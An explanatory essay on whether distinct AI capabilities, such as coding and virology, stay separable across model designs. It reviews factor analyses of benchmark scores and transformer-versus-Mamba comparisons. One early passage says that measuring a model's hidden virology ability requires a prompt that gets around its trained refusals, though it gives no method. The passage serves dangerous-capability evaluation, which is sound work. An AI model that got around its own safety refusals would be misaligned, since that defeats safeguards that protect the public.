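# Whether Distinct AI Capabilities Remain Independent as Architectures Change

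## What it means for two capabilities to be independent

AI systems are good at some things and bad at others, often in ways people wouldn't guess. A language model may write software at a professional level and still do poorly on questions that a working virologist would find routine. These gaps matter for safety because some abilities are dangerous. Developers test whether new models could help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network, and they mostly test each field separately. They therefore treat a model with weak virology scores as a low biological risk, however good its code is.

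If the developer of such a model changes its design, the successor may or may not still write expert code without expert knowledge of virology. Perhaps any system has to learn the two subjects from different material, and the gap will last until someone supplies the virology material. Or perhaps the gap results only from how present systems learn, and a design that is better at turning general skill into particular knowledge would close it without anyone intending that. Two abilities that have improved together in every model so far could also separate in the next one, with one improving without the other.

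The gap between two abilities can change from one model generation to the next. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) compared two of Google's models with the human average on two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 2 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and about 1 below it on a set of visual puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.3 above on the mathematics and 0.5 above on the puzzles, so the gap shrank from 3.0 standard deviations to 1.8. Two benchmarks are very few, and the calculation was only meant to illustrate a method.

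Unevenness, usually called "jaggedness," is different from independence. If every model scored exactly 20 points lower on biology than on coding, every model would be uneven, but you could calculate its biology score exactly from its coding score.

### Ability, tendency and access

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety group Apollo Research, define a capability as what a system can do under ideal conditions, when someone prompts it well and gives it adequate resources. They warn that what it does in realistic conditions may be very different. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) say that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". On either account, a capability underlies the test score. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) treats capabilities as latent factors, the hidden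 properties of a system that cause differences in test performance. The same low score can come from missing knowledge, a badly worded prompt, or a refusal to answer.

A propensity is what a system tends to do in ordinary use. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with high communication skill and a low tendency to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks than its skill alone would suggest. The effects of a propensity can easily be mistaken for a gap in capability. Suppose a developer has trained a capable model to decline all virology questions. It will score near zero on a virology test and high on a coding test, so the two capabilities will look independent, even if a prompt that gets around the refusals would show that the model can answer the virology questions. Testing whether two capabilities are independent therefore requires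 getting past the refusals first.

An affordance is a means of acting on the world that someone gives to a system, such as a tool, an account or network access. In an example from Stix and colleagues, a model may be able to correspond with strangers by email but cannot do so without access to a mail service. Sources differ on what counts as an affordance. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) counts the components and design of an AI agent as affordances, and executing code as a capability. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, lists the ability to use tools under capabilities and access to tools under affordances. Separating skill from access in this way helps in thinking about coupling, because connecting a model to a search engine may raise both its coding score and its virology score without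 changing anything inside the model.

### Three meanings of "architecture"

When people say that a new architecture might close a gap, they can mean quite different things.

In its narrowest sense, "architecture" means the design of the network. A modern model consists of layers of simple units, and the strengths of the connections between them are numbers, called parameters, that the model learns in training. The design determines which units connect to which and how information flows between them. Most leading models use the transformer, a design with an "attention" mechanism that picks out the parts of the input that matter most at each step (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

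People also use "architecture" to mean the training procedure. In pretraining, the first stage, the model gains a broad base of information as its parameters are gradually adjusted to improve its predictions on billions or trillions of examples. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data to adapt the model to a task or improve it in one field. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever produced a good output, such as a program that passes its tests, and weakens whatever produced a bad one. Two developers could train the same network design differently and get different sets of abilities. Morris and colleagues suggest that more or different pretraining data might even out a model's profile, while reinforcement learning on checkable answers might make it more jagged. They present both as possibilities to measure, not findings.

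The widest meaning includes the system around the model: its tools, memory, any other models it works with, and the software that lets it plan and act over many steps (often called scaffolding). For example, GPT-5 is a model, while Bengio and colleagues describe ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

The three layers differ greatly in how hard they are to change. A company can add a tool in a day, but a new network design normally means pretraining again from scratch, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. So when Morris and colleagues call jaggedness a structural property of "current architectures and scaling paradigms", it matters in practice which layer the structure is in. A gap caused by the network design may last for years, while one caused by a missing tool could close within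 a week, and testing the model without tools wouldn't show that this was about to happen.

### Three tests, which can disagree

One way to test whether two capabilities are independent is to compare their scores across many models. The capabilities are statistically independent if, across those models, knowing a model's level of one gives you no information about its level of the other. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, which ranges from −1 to +1 and equals +1 when the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. A correlation of zero doesn't guarantee independence, because two scores can be related along a curve and show no straight-line trend. This test requires only a table of results, so it can be done without training any models or having access to their internals.

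The second test is to train a model for one ability while withholding the other, and see whether the first still develops fully. The third is to take a finished model that has both, remove one, and see what happens to the other. Both tests go back to the psychologist Saul Sternberg's idea that a mental process has separately modifiable parts when each part can change without affecting the rest, as Kersten (2016) reports in *Process vs. Processor Accounts of Stage Models*. Versions of the removal test already exist for language models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), disabling the units that language tasks depended on caused grammatical errors in the output of six models but left their reasoning largely intact. Disabling the units for physical reasoning had the reverse effect.

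The first test requires far fewer resources than the other two, but it isn't enough on its own because it involves only observation, while the others involve intervention. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) similarly argues that a correlation between a language model's internal activity and neural activity in the brain shows that the two are alike, but cannot show whether stages of processing are separable.

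The training test and the removal test can also give different results. A model might be able to learn coding without any biology, but if it learns both, it may store them in overlapping parameters, so that removing the biology would damage its coding. The reverse could happen too. A model might need arithmetic to learn physics but not to answer most physics questions afterwards. Removing arithmetic would then leave its physics mostly intact, even though the model could not have learned physics without arithmetic.

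Neither test requires an ability to be located in a specific part of the network, though abilities sometimes seem to be. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) found that language and arithmetic tasks appear to use largely separate circuits in five models. But Kersten stresses that Sternberg's parts are operations that take place over time and need not be components with a location in space. Two abilities could be separable in training even if both are spread across the whole network.

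### An invented example

Here are four made-up models, with scores out of 100 on a coding test and a biology test. The last row is a made-up experiment on the best model.

| Invented model | Coding | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 25 |
| B | 40 | 45 |
| C | 60 | 62 |
| D | 80 | 79 |
| D, retrained without biology texts | 80 | 30 |

Across models A to D, the correlation between coding and biology scores is 0.999. The best-fit line puts the biology score at about 8 plus 0.9 times the coding score, so it predicts a biology score of 80 for any model that scores 80 on coding. Someone who had seen only these four models might well conclude that the tests measure one underlying ability, and that a model couldn't be good at coding without being good at biology.

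The retrained model can code but lacks the biology ability, which puts it 50 points off the trend line relating the two. Coding and biology ability are therefore separable by the training test, even though they are almost perfectly correlated.

These findings are consistent because all four developers in the story trained on the same broad mixture of text, including programs and biology papers, and the larger models absorbed more of everything. Size and data raised both scores, so the scores could rise together without either one affecting the other. Adding the retrained model to the other four lowers the correlation from 0.999 to 0.53, though no fact about coding or biology has changed. The correlation describes the models people have chosen to build. Real benchmark scores also tend to rise together, and researchers have run real versions of the filtering experiment.

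The removal test might still give the opposite result. Suppose an engineer switches off the units in the original model D that biology depends on most, and biology falls to 35 and coding to 55. A developer who planned to sell a coding model without biology would conclude that filtering the data works, but that switching off units in the trained model damages coding too much.

### Degree, direction and design

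Most real cases will be less clear-cut than a loss of 49 points on biology and none on coding. If the retrained model had scored 75 on coding, it would have lost about a tenth of a point on coding for each point lost on biology, which is a weak coupling. For most purposes, that ratio is more useful than a yes or no answer about whether the two capabilities are independent.

How independent two capabilities are also seems to differ between model families. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compared paired models to find the internal channels whose activity differed most for each ability. The channels for mathematics, science and code in English overlapped partially, and generally more in the LLaMA-2 family than in Qwen2.5. Shared channels are only indirect evidence of coupling, because two abilities can share a channel without either needing the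 other. Both families are transformers, so the difference may well come from training.

Coupling can also be one-way or two-way. Interpreting a virology paper requires the ability to read, but a model can read without knowing any virology, so that coupling is one-way. Writing programs and finding faults in them plausibly depend on each other, which would make their coupling two-way. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment for testing one-way prerequisites. The experiment trains small models of 70 to 410 million parameters on synthetic biographies, and it separates recalling one stored fact from answering questions that chain two facts. If recall is a prerequisite for chaining, the models should acquire recall first.

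Retraining model D without the biology texts showed that coding did not need them, but it did not test whether biology needs code. Suppose a second run leaves out all the programs instead, and coding falls from 80 to 20 while biology falls from 79 to 60. This would show that the model's biology ability depended partly on the code, perhaps because code gave it practice at careful step-by-step reasoning. Even then, better coding would not necessarily bring better biology. What a model learns from code may be necessary for biology but not sufficient, since a model that reasons very well still has to learn the facts of virology.

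Where the retrained model could get the missing texts depends on the architecture, in all three senses. The model scores 30 on biology with no outside help. With a search tool, it might score 65, because it could then apply its general reading skill to those texts. The abilities are much less separable in the system with search than in the bare model. The EU code accounts for changes like this. It allows a developer to treat a new model as similarly safe to an older one only if the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a small margin, *and* has no known differences that could foreseeably increase the risk materially. The differences to check include architectural details and affordances.

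## Correlations among benchmark scores, and how they have shifted

Language models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others. Researchers have checked this in samples ranging from a few dozen models to several thousand, and nearly all the correlations they report are positive. The psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern, now called a positive manifold, in human test scores in 1904. He explained it by a single general ability, *g*. If AI systems have something like *g*, coding and biology skills may stay correlated in the next architecture, but the correlation could disappear if it has some other cause.

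*AI Cartography* (2026) formally models independent capabilities by assuming that each benchmark measures its own hidden ability and that no two of these abilities covary. It says many leaderboards rely on this assumption. Real benchmark scores don't come close to fitting this model.

### Components and factors

Suppose many models have been scored on twelve benchmarks, and each benchmark's scores are rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The total variance is then 12. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the twelve scores that varies most across models, with the squared weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is an eigenvalue. The eigenvalue would be 12 if all the benchmarks were perfectly correlated, and 1 if no two of them were correlated. Dividing it by 12 gives the share of variance that the component explains.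 Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.

When all pairs of *K* benchmarks have the same correlation *r*, the first component explains (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K* of the variance, which is (1 + *r*)/2 for two benchmarks. For the four invented models tested on coding and biology, the first component explains 99.95% of the variance. Adding the retrained model lowers this to about 76%, since one unusual model can change the correlation that much in a small sample.

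The formula also shows why percentages from different studies are hard to compare. Even with no correlation, the first component would explain 50% of the variance on two benchmarks, 25% on four and 8% on twelve.

Factor analysis assumes that *x* = *Lf* + *e*, where *x* is an AI model's list of scores, *f* is its levels on a few hidden factors, *L* is the loadings (how strongly each benchmark reflects each factor), and *e* is whatever is peculiar to one benchmark, such as a confusing answer format. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) explains that PCA amounts to assuming that *e* is zero. Factor analysts often report a factor's share of the *common* variance, the part that the factors explain together, and this can be much larger than its share of the total. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) points out that if you extract only one factor,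 its share of the common variance is 100% whatever the data. With several factors, analysts can rotate them without changing the fit, so the split between them is partly a matter of choice.

Researchers also have to decide how many factors are real. Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which means it explains more variance than a single benchmark would. But even purely random scores for 60 models on 44 benchmarks would produce well over a dozen such components. Horn's parallel analysis is stricter. It repeatedly shuffles each benchmark's scores among the models, which removes any real link between benchmarks, and recomputes the eigenvalues each time. A component counts only if its eigenvalue is larger than that of the corresponding component in 95% of the shuffled tables.

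### One factor, three or eight

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reported the first factor analysis of language models and concluded that their capabilities are "not monolithic". It found three factors: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling in the narrow sense of predicting text. The factors correlated only moderately, between 0.22 and 0.51. The statistical fit was poor by the usual standards, as expected with 29 models, but a second method better suited to small samples grouped the tasks similarly.

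Two versions of InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, scored 3.6 and 3.1 on the reasoning factor. The next-best model scored 1.0, and most of the rest scored below zero. So the factor mostly separates two closely related models from the other 27, and it may reflect what OpenAI did to those two more than any general fact about reasoning.

Their data include weak evidence about architecture, if the term covers training procedure. Instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) was correlated with higher reasoning scores (0.44) and lower language-modelling scores (−0.50). Changing the training procedure may therefore raise one ability while lowering another, but the comparison is observational and the confidence intervals are wide.

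Later studies mostly found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac (2024), whose work Kearns describes, removed near-duplicates from a set of 3,862 models on a public leaderboard, leaving 591. A general factor explained 65.6% of the variance in their scores on twelve tests. The 85% figure in a 2023 preprint comes from an earlier analysis. Ilić and Gignac preferred to say the factor measures "achievement" rather than intelligence. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it at more than 0.76. The paper describes this partly as a fault in current testing, since many benchmarks seem to measure the same thing, and proposes a new set of basic cognitive tasks.

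The most recent analysis, Zhu's, uses a leaderboard snapshot from 6 July 2026. Each row is a configuration, meaning one model at one setting of reasoning effort, and 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported only one factor, since the second eigenvalue was 0.91 and needed to exceed 1.57. The four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use therefore did not form a separate factor. Both 2026 studies take their scores from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, so they shouldn't count as two independent confirmations.

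| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, explaining 33%, 31% and 17% of variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor, 66% of variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Five factors, the largest with 72% of common variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% of variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | One factor; first component 79% of variance |

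Maimon and colleagues (2026) are the outlier, with eight factors from 60 models on 44 benchmarks. According to Zhu, they used Kaiser's rule together with a threshold for total variance explained, and the choice of rule may account for much of the difference. But they also used far more benchmarks than any study in the table, and a wider set of tests is more likely to reveal minor abilities. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) falls in between, with one factor explaining almost 70% of the variance in its data and up to three passing parallel analysis. The studies all find a large first factor but differ on how much else there is.

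### Epoch's index and the "Claudiness" component

The research organisation Epoch AI uses the first factor for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 39 benchmarks into a single score for each model. In a separate comparison of 17 benchmarks (Epoch also gives the count as 15), the median correlation was 0.73. The median was 0.79 between benchmarks on the same subject and 0.68 between benchmarks on different subjects. A mathematics benchmark therefore predicts a model's rank in coding nearly as well as one coding benchmark predicts another. Individual benchmarks' correlations with the index ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, so the single score describes some of them much better than others. It is less clear whether such an index can predict dangerous capabilities, since they may be among those it predicts badly.

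Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to the scores behind the index. The first component explains about half of the variance, well below the 75% to 79% in the 2026 leaderboard studies. One likely reason is that the benchmarks are more varied, including video, computer use and a factory-building game. Epoch also estimated many missing scores from those of similar models, which could have raised or lowered the figure.

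The second component was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it tended to be good at agentic tasks (long tasks that involve taking actions) and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch's explanation is that Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and that this didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. This resembles the reasoning factor of 2023, where one company's models also stood apart. The second component may reflect what one developer chose to train for rather than a separate dimension of ability.

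### What could produce a general factor

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can only raise that ability, which improves everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many abilities, and improving each one takes completely separate work. Scores still rise together in this world because customers want models that can do everything and developers pay for the work.

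Psychologists have argued over a similar problem for a century, and they have found ways that a positive manifold (positive correlations among scores on different tests) can arise without a single general ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) mentions two that apply well to language models.

Godfrey Thomson proposed the first in 1916. Suppose models differ independently in a thousand small skills, such as handling dates or carrying a digit, and each benchmark draws on a random 700 of them. Any two benchmarks will share about 490 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 490/700, or 0.7. With twelve such benchmarks, the first component would explain 72.5% of the variance. This is close to what the 2026 studies found, although the example includes no general ability and its correlations come entirely from shared skills.

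The second is mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and help each other grow. Suppose two abilities would reach levels *a* and *b* on their own, where *a* and *b* are independent across models and have the same variance. If each ability gains 0.4 points for every point of the other, they settle at *x* = *a* + 0.4*y* and *y* = *b* + 0.4*x*. Across many models, *x* and *y* correlate at 0.69.

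These explanations imply different outcomes under a new design. In the deep world, a developer who improved coding would also improve biology, whether or not they wanted to, while in the contingent world biology would stay the same. Under Thomson's model, the effect on biology would depend on which skills the developer improved, because the two subjects share only some of their skills. Mutualism involves real coupling, but through whatever process lets one ability help the other, and a new training procedure could strengthen or stop that process.

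Krakauer distinguishes the statistical *g*, the first component of a set of tests, from the psychological *g*, a real capacity that causes the scores. Finding the statistical *g* in a table of correlations doesn't establish that the psychological *g* exists.

Epoch AI treats the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence. Both assessments seem right, though neither piece of evidence is decisive. A developer might buy specialised data for one industry and find that it improves the model at everything. Epoch suggests testing models on unusual tasks they haven't seen in training, then checking whether the scores follow the general component. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what was in the training data. Benchmarks that top models fail also get more attention than the rest,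 which would make the general component look weaker than it is.

### Removing size and date

Bigger models tend to be better at most things, so a general factor might be little more than a measure of model size. Kearns tested this on 4,395 openly available models, using 19 subtasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and reasoning problems. For each subtask, he fitted a curve relating scores to parameter count and subtracted it, then correlated what was left across subtasks. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.7 to 9.3, out of a possible 19. So about three quarters of the average correlation remains when size is held constant.

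In a second analysis, Kearns found that an ordinary factor model gave one dominant factor with 72% of the common variance. His own model, which includes the AI models' size and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, gave three main factors with 41%, 36% and 14%. From this he draws a stronger conclusion, that the dominant factor was "illusory", a stand-in for size.

His results don't really support this. He also fitted a model with the S-shaped curve but without size, and its three main factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor had already broken up in that model, and adding size changed one figure by one percentage point. The rescaling, which stretches differences near the top and bottom of the scale, broke it up. That effect may not be general, because when Zhu applied a similar rescaling to the 2026 data, the first factor's share rose from 74.5%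 to 91.8%.

Developers of leading models mostly don't publish parameter counts, so Zhu used release date instead. Release date explained about half of the variation in scores on the first factor. Removing the date trend from every benchmark lowered the first factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the change is wide, running from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Removing the date trend also removes real progress, because newer models have better data and training methods.

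The range of release dates in a sample matters for the same reason. Epoch AI notes that models released far apart in time will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and this alone raises its correlations with other benchmarks. Rankings can differ much more when a benchmark covers models from only a few recent months.

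After all these corrections, the correlations are lower but still clearly positive, so size and date can't fully explain them. Other possible explanations include the amount and quality of training data and the developer's budget. The effect of network design is also almost untested, because nearly all of these models are transformers trained on similar text. Comparisons of different designs trained on equal data test it more directly.

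Even when only one factor survives, a single number can leave out useful information. Zhu hid one work-related benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, while a three-factor summary explained 81%, even though parallel analysis had kept only one factor. The gain was small, and it reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. Still, it suggests that the scores contain some usable structure too weak for a factor test on 96 rows to detect.

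### Did the general factor weaken after 2024?

Krakauer claims most directly that the structure of abilities changes with architecture. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and grouped them into four periods by how developers were building models. Four benchmarks had enough scores to compare: MMLU (knowledge of many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Only 22 models had scores on all four.

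| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component | Second eigenvalue, as published | Second eigenvalue, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2019 to Feb 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| Mar 2023 to Mar 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Apr to Sep 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Sep 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

According to Krakauer, the general factor was strongest while every company was improving its models the same way, with larger networks and more data, and it weakened as companies began to specialise. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in this last period. He suggests that a second dimension appeared then, with depth of search at one end and breadth of recall at the other.

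The last column of the table corrects a scaling error. The eigenvalues for four benchmarks must add up to 4, but in the first period the published values exceed that. A 79% share means a first eigenvalue of about 3.17, and adding the published second eigenvalue of 1.24 gives 4.41. Krakauer's formulas divide by the number of models *n* when standardising the scores but by *n* − 1 when computing the correlations, which inflates every eigenvalue by a factor of *n*/(*n* − 1). The inflation is small for eight models but 50% for three. His appendix gives 0.24 and 0.42 for the two middle periods, which match the rescaled values exactly. After the correction, the first period no longer passes Kaiser's rule for a second factor, but the last period still does, at 1.41.

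But the last period has only four models. Krakauer says this is too few to confirm a second factor, and that parallel analysis can't be applied to it. Four models are also too few to establish the first factor. Its 64% share corresponds to an eigenvalue of 2.56. In his shuffled tables with seven models, the first eigenvalue is at least that large 5% of the time, and with four models it would happen more often. The fall from 92% to 64% is therefore almost no evidence of a real change.

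The two middle periods, with seven models each, make a better comparison. On five benchmarks, including the newly added GPQA Diamond (a set of very hard science questions), the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% in the earlier period to 77% in the later one. Krakauer attributes this to companies building their models differently. He argues that a general upward trend can't be responsible, because models within a period came out only months apart. However, the earlier period lasted thirteen months and the later one six. A longer period contains more of the trend, which would raise its first component's share even if nothing else had changed. Reasoning models can't explain the fall, since Krakauer places them all in the last period.

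Saturation is the main rival explanation. As models approach the top score on a benchmark, the real differences between them shrink, while the random error in each score may not. Suppose four benchmarks measure the same ability, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. When the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the benchmarks correlate at 0.98 and the first component explains 98% of the variance. When the true scores cluster near the maximum and their standard deviation falls to 3 points, the correlation drops to 0.5 and the first component explains only 62.5% of the variance, even though the structure of ability hasn't changed.

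Krakauer's data meet the conditions for this. The average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the two middle periods, and he warns that a benchmark loses its power to separate models once scores exceed about 90%. The correlation between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was only 0.04, which he takes to mean that code generation and difficult general knowledge are nearly independent. But MMLU-Pro is recent, so the models with scores on both are mostly newer ones that were already close to the ceiling on HumanEval. Saturation may not explain the whole fall, however, because GPQA Diamond was far from saturated in mid-2024, and including it made the fall slightly larger, from 92% to 77% instead of to 80%.

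Pooling all the models shows much less change. As Krakauer added models in order of release, the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks stayed above 90% and ended at 93%. He replies that the older models hide the recent change, which is a fair point because a long time span inflates correlations. Removing the time trend lowers the share to 81% on four benchmarks and 77% on five, but all the correlations stay positive.

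The paper's other evidence of change is weaker than it looks. Krakauer reports that the effective number of dimensions on five benchmarks rose from 1.3 to 1.9. But the first component explains 90% of the variance in his full set of 19 models, so this measure can't exceed 1.23 for that set, which is the value he gives elsewhere. He also describes a "great rotation" in the direction of the first component, but this was a change of 6.4 degrees caused by adding a single model, DeepSeek V3.

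Krakauer further argues that abilities trade off against each other once the general factor is removed. After he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between them were negative, with an average of −0.24. This is mostly a result of the arithmetic. When all the benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, as these do, removing it leaves remainders that add up to about zero for each model, so a positive remainder on one benchmark has to be offset by negative ones on others. For five benchmarks with equally large remainders, the average correlation is −1/4 for any set of models. The negative average is therefore not evidence for or against trade-offs between abilities. MATH and GPQA Diamond remained positively correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, which suggests two loose groups under the general factor. But these groups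 are unstable. After the same adjustment, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.92 within the earlier of the two middle periods and at 0.13 within the later one.

The 2026 studies partly test the claim that ability has split into separate dimensions, since they include many reasoning models and mostly use newer benchmarks. Their first factors still explain 75% to 79% of the variance. If reasoning models had split ability into two dimensions, Zhu's analysis of twelve benchmarks would have had a decent chance of finding the second, but it didn't find one. It is still quite possible that the correlations have weakened somewhat since 2023. Settling this would require comparing a few dozen models from each side of the change, using the same unsaturated benchmarks and equal time spans, which nobody has done yet.

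### Unevenness within one model

These figures all describe populations of models, while the jaggedness index from Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind describes a single model. It measures how widely the model's scores spread after each has been put on a human scale. For their illustrative pair of tests, in mathematics and visual puzzles, the index is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. With two tests, the index is half the gap between the scores, so a different pair could easily have shown the newer model to be more uneven.

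A falling index also doesn't show that two abilities have become coupled. If a developer closed the gap by training on a large set of purchased puzzles, the index would fall to zero, but the two abilities would be as separable as before.

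## Comparisons of network designs trained on the same data

To isolate the effect of network design, researchers train two designs of about the same size on the same text and compare them on each ability. They have done this for several alternatives to the standard transformer, mostly since 2024.

Suppose design X scores 80 on coding and 40 on biology, and design Y scores 70 and 60 after the same training. The relative levels of the two abilities differ between designs, but this doesn't show that coding depends on biology in either one. To test that, researchers would have to retrain each design without the biology texts. If X still scored 80 on coding while Y fell from 70 to 50, coding would depend on biology in Y but not in X. Most published comparisons measure only the relative levels.

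### Attention and fixed-size memory

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In a transformer, each attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of which is a list of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. If one key matches far better than the rest, the output is almost an exact copy of that token's value. The model must store the keys and values of every token so far, so its working memory grows with the length of the text.

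State-space models, such as Mamba and its successor Mamba-2, avoid this growth by keeping a fixed-size block of numbers, called the state. The model updates the state each time it reads a token and predicts the next token from the state. Gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet also have fixed-size memories but update them by different rules. Researchers often call these "linear" models because the time they take to process a text grows only in proportion to its length.

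### Copying a long input

The simplest task that separates the two kinds of memory is to read a random string and repeat it. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in *Repeat After Me* (2024) that a fixed-size memory limits how well any model can do this. After reading the string, the model has only its state to work from, so it can't produce more different copies than the state has possible values. A 10-bit state, for example, has 1,024 possible values, enough to distinguish all 676 two-letter strings. But there are 17,576 three-letter strings, so the model could copy at most 6% of them correctly, however long it was trained.

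A transformer's memory grows with the input, so this limit doesn't apply. The paper describes a two-layer transformer that copies by lookup. It takes the last *n* tokens it has written, finds the same *n* tokens in the input, and writes the token that follows them. This can fail only if a run of *n* tokens occurs twice in the input. For 300 random letters and *n* = 5, the chance of that is under 1%. Transformers that the researchers trained to copy seemed to use a similar method, since their accuracy began to drop when the input contained repeated runs of five or more tokens.

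The proof doesn't fully explain why real state-space models copy badly, though. A state of 1,000 32-bit numbers can hold about 2,000 tokens, but trained models fail on much shorter inputs. In experiments with models of about 160 million parameters, Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero on strings only slightly longer, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually. The gap therefore comes only partly from how much each design can store, and partly from how easily it learns to copy.

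Mamba's performance depended on the order of the task. In one version, the model read a string, then had to find a given sequence in it and report what followed. Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those it had trained on. When the sequence came before the string, Mamba handled the longer strings perfectly, because it could ignore everything before the match.

### Good prediction with poor recall

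Jelassi and colleagues also compared pretrained Mamba models with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same dataset, at sizes from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The Mamba models generally had slightly lower perplexity, the standard measure of next-token prediction, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

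The models then read a phone book and had to give one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia model did better than the largest Mamba model, which is nearly seven times its size.

A model can predict text well and still fail to recall exact details from much earlier in the text, because perplexity averages over all tokens and few of them require such recall. Suppose one token in a thousand does, and a transformer gives the right token a probability of 0.9 while a state-space model gives it 0.01. If the two predict everything else equally well, the state-space model's perplexity is only 0.45% higher, or 10.045 instead of 10. A tiny advantage on the other 999 tokens would more than offset this. A developer who switched designs and looked only at perplexity could therefore fail to notice that the new model had lost most of this ability.

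Ordinary text is also easier to remember than random text, since much of it is predictable. When the researchers shuffled the words of natural passages, both designs copied them less accurately, and the largest Mamba model got none of the 300-token passages right.

### Adding a few attention layers

Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, ran a larger comparison at Nvidia. They trained a transformer, a pure Mamba-2 model and a hybrid of the two, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same 3.5 trillion tokens.

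| Model | Average on 12 standard benchmarks | MMLU, with five example questions | Phone-book lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 53.2 | 50.1 | Near-perfect up to about 4,000 tokens |
| Mamba-2 | 54.7 | 48.7 | Unreliable beyond about 1,000 tokens |
| Hybrid | 55.8 | 53.6 | Perfect up to about 5,500 tokens |

Of the hybrid's 56 layers, 4 use attention, 24 are Mamba-2 layers, and 28 process each token separately. A few attention layers can be enough because each one keeps a record of every token, so the exact digits of a phone number are still available when the model is asked for them. Like the transformer's memory, the hybrid's grows with the length of the text, but in only 4 layers rather than 32. After further training on longer inputs, a version of the hybrid answered correctly from phone books of more than 150,000 tokens.

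The Mamba-2 layers may also help with the lookup. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) explains that a lookup usually takes two steps. The model first has to attach information about the previous token to each token, and then search for the token that carries the right information. A plain transformer normally uses one attention layer for each step. In a hybrid, the state-space layers could plausibly do the first step, since it involves only neighbouring tokens.

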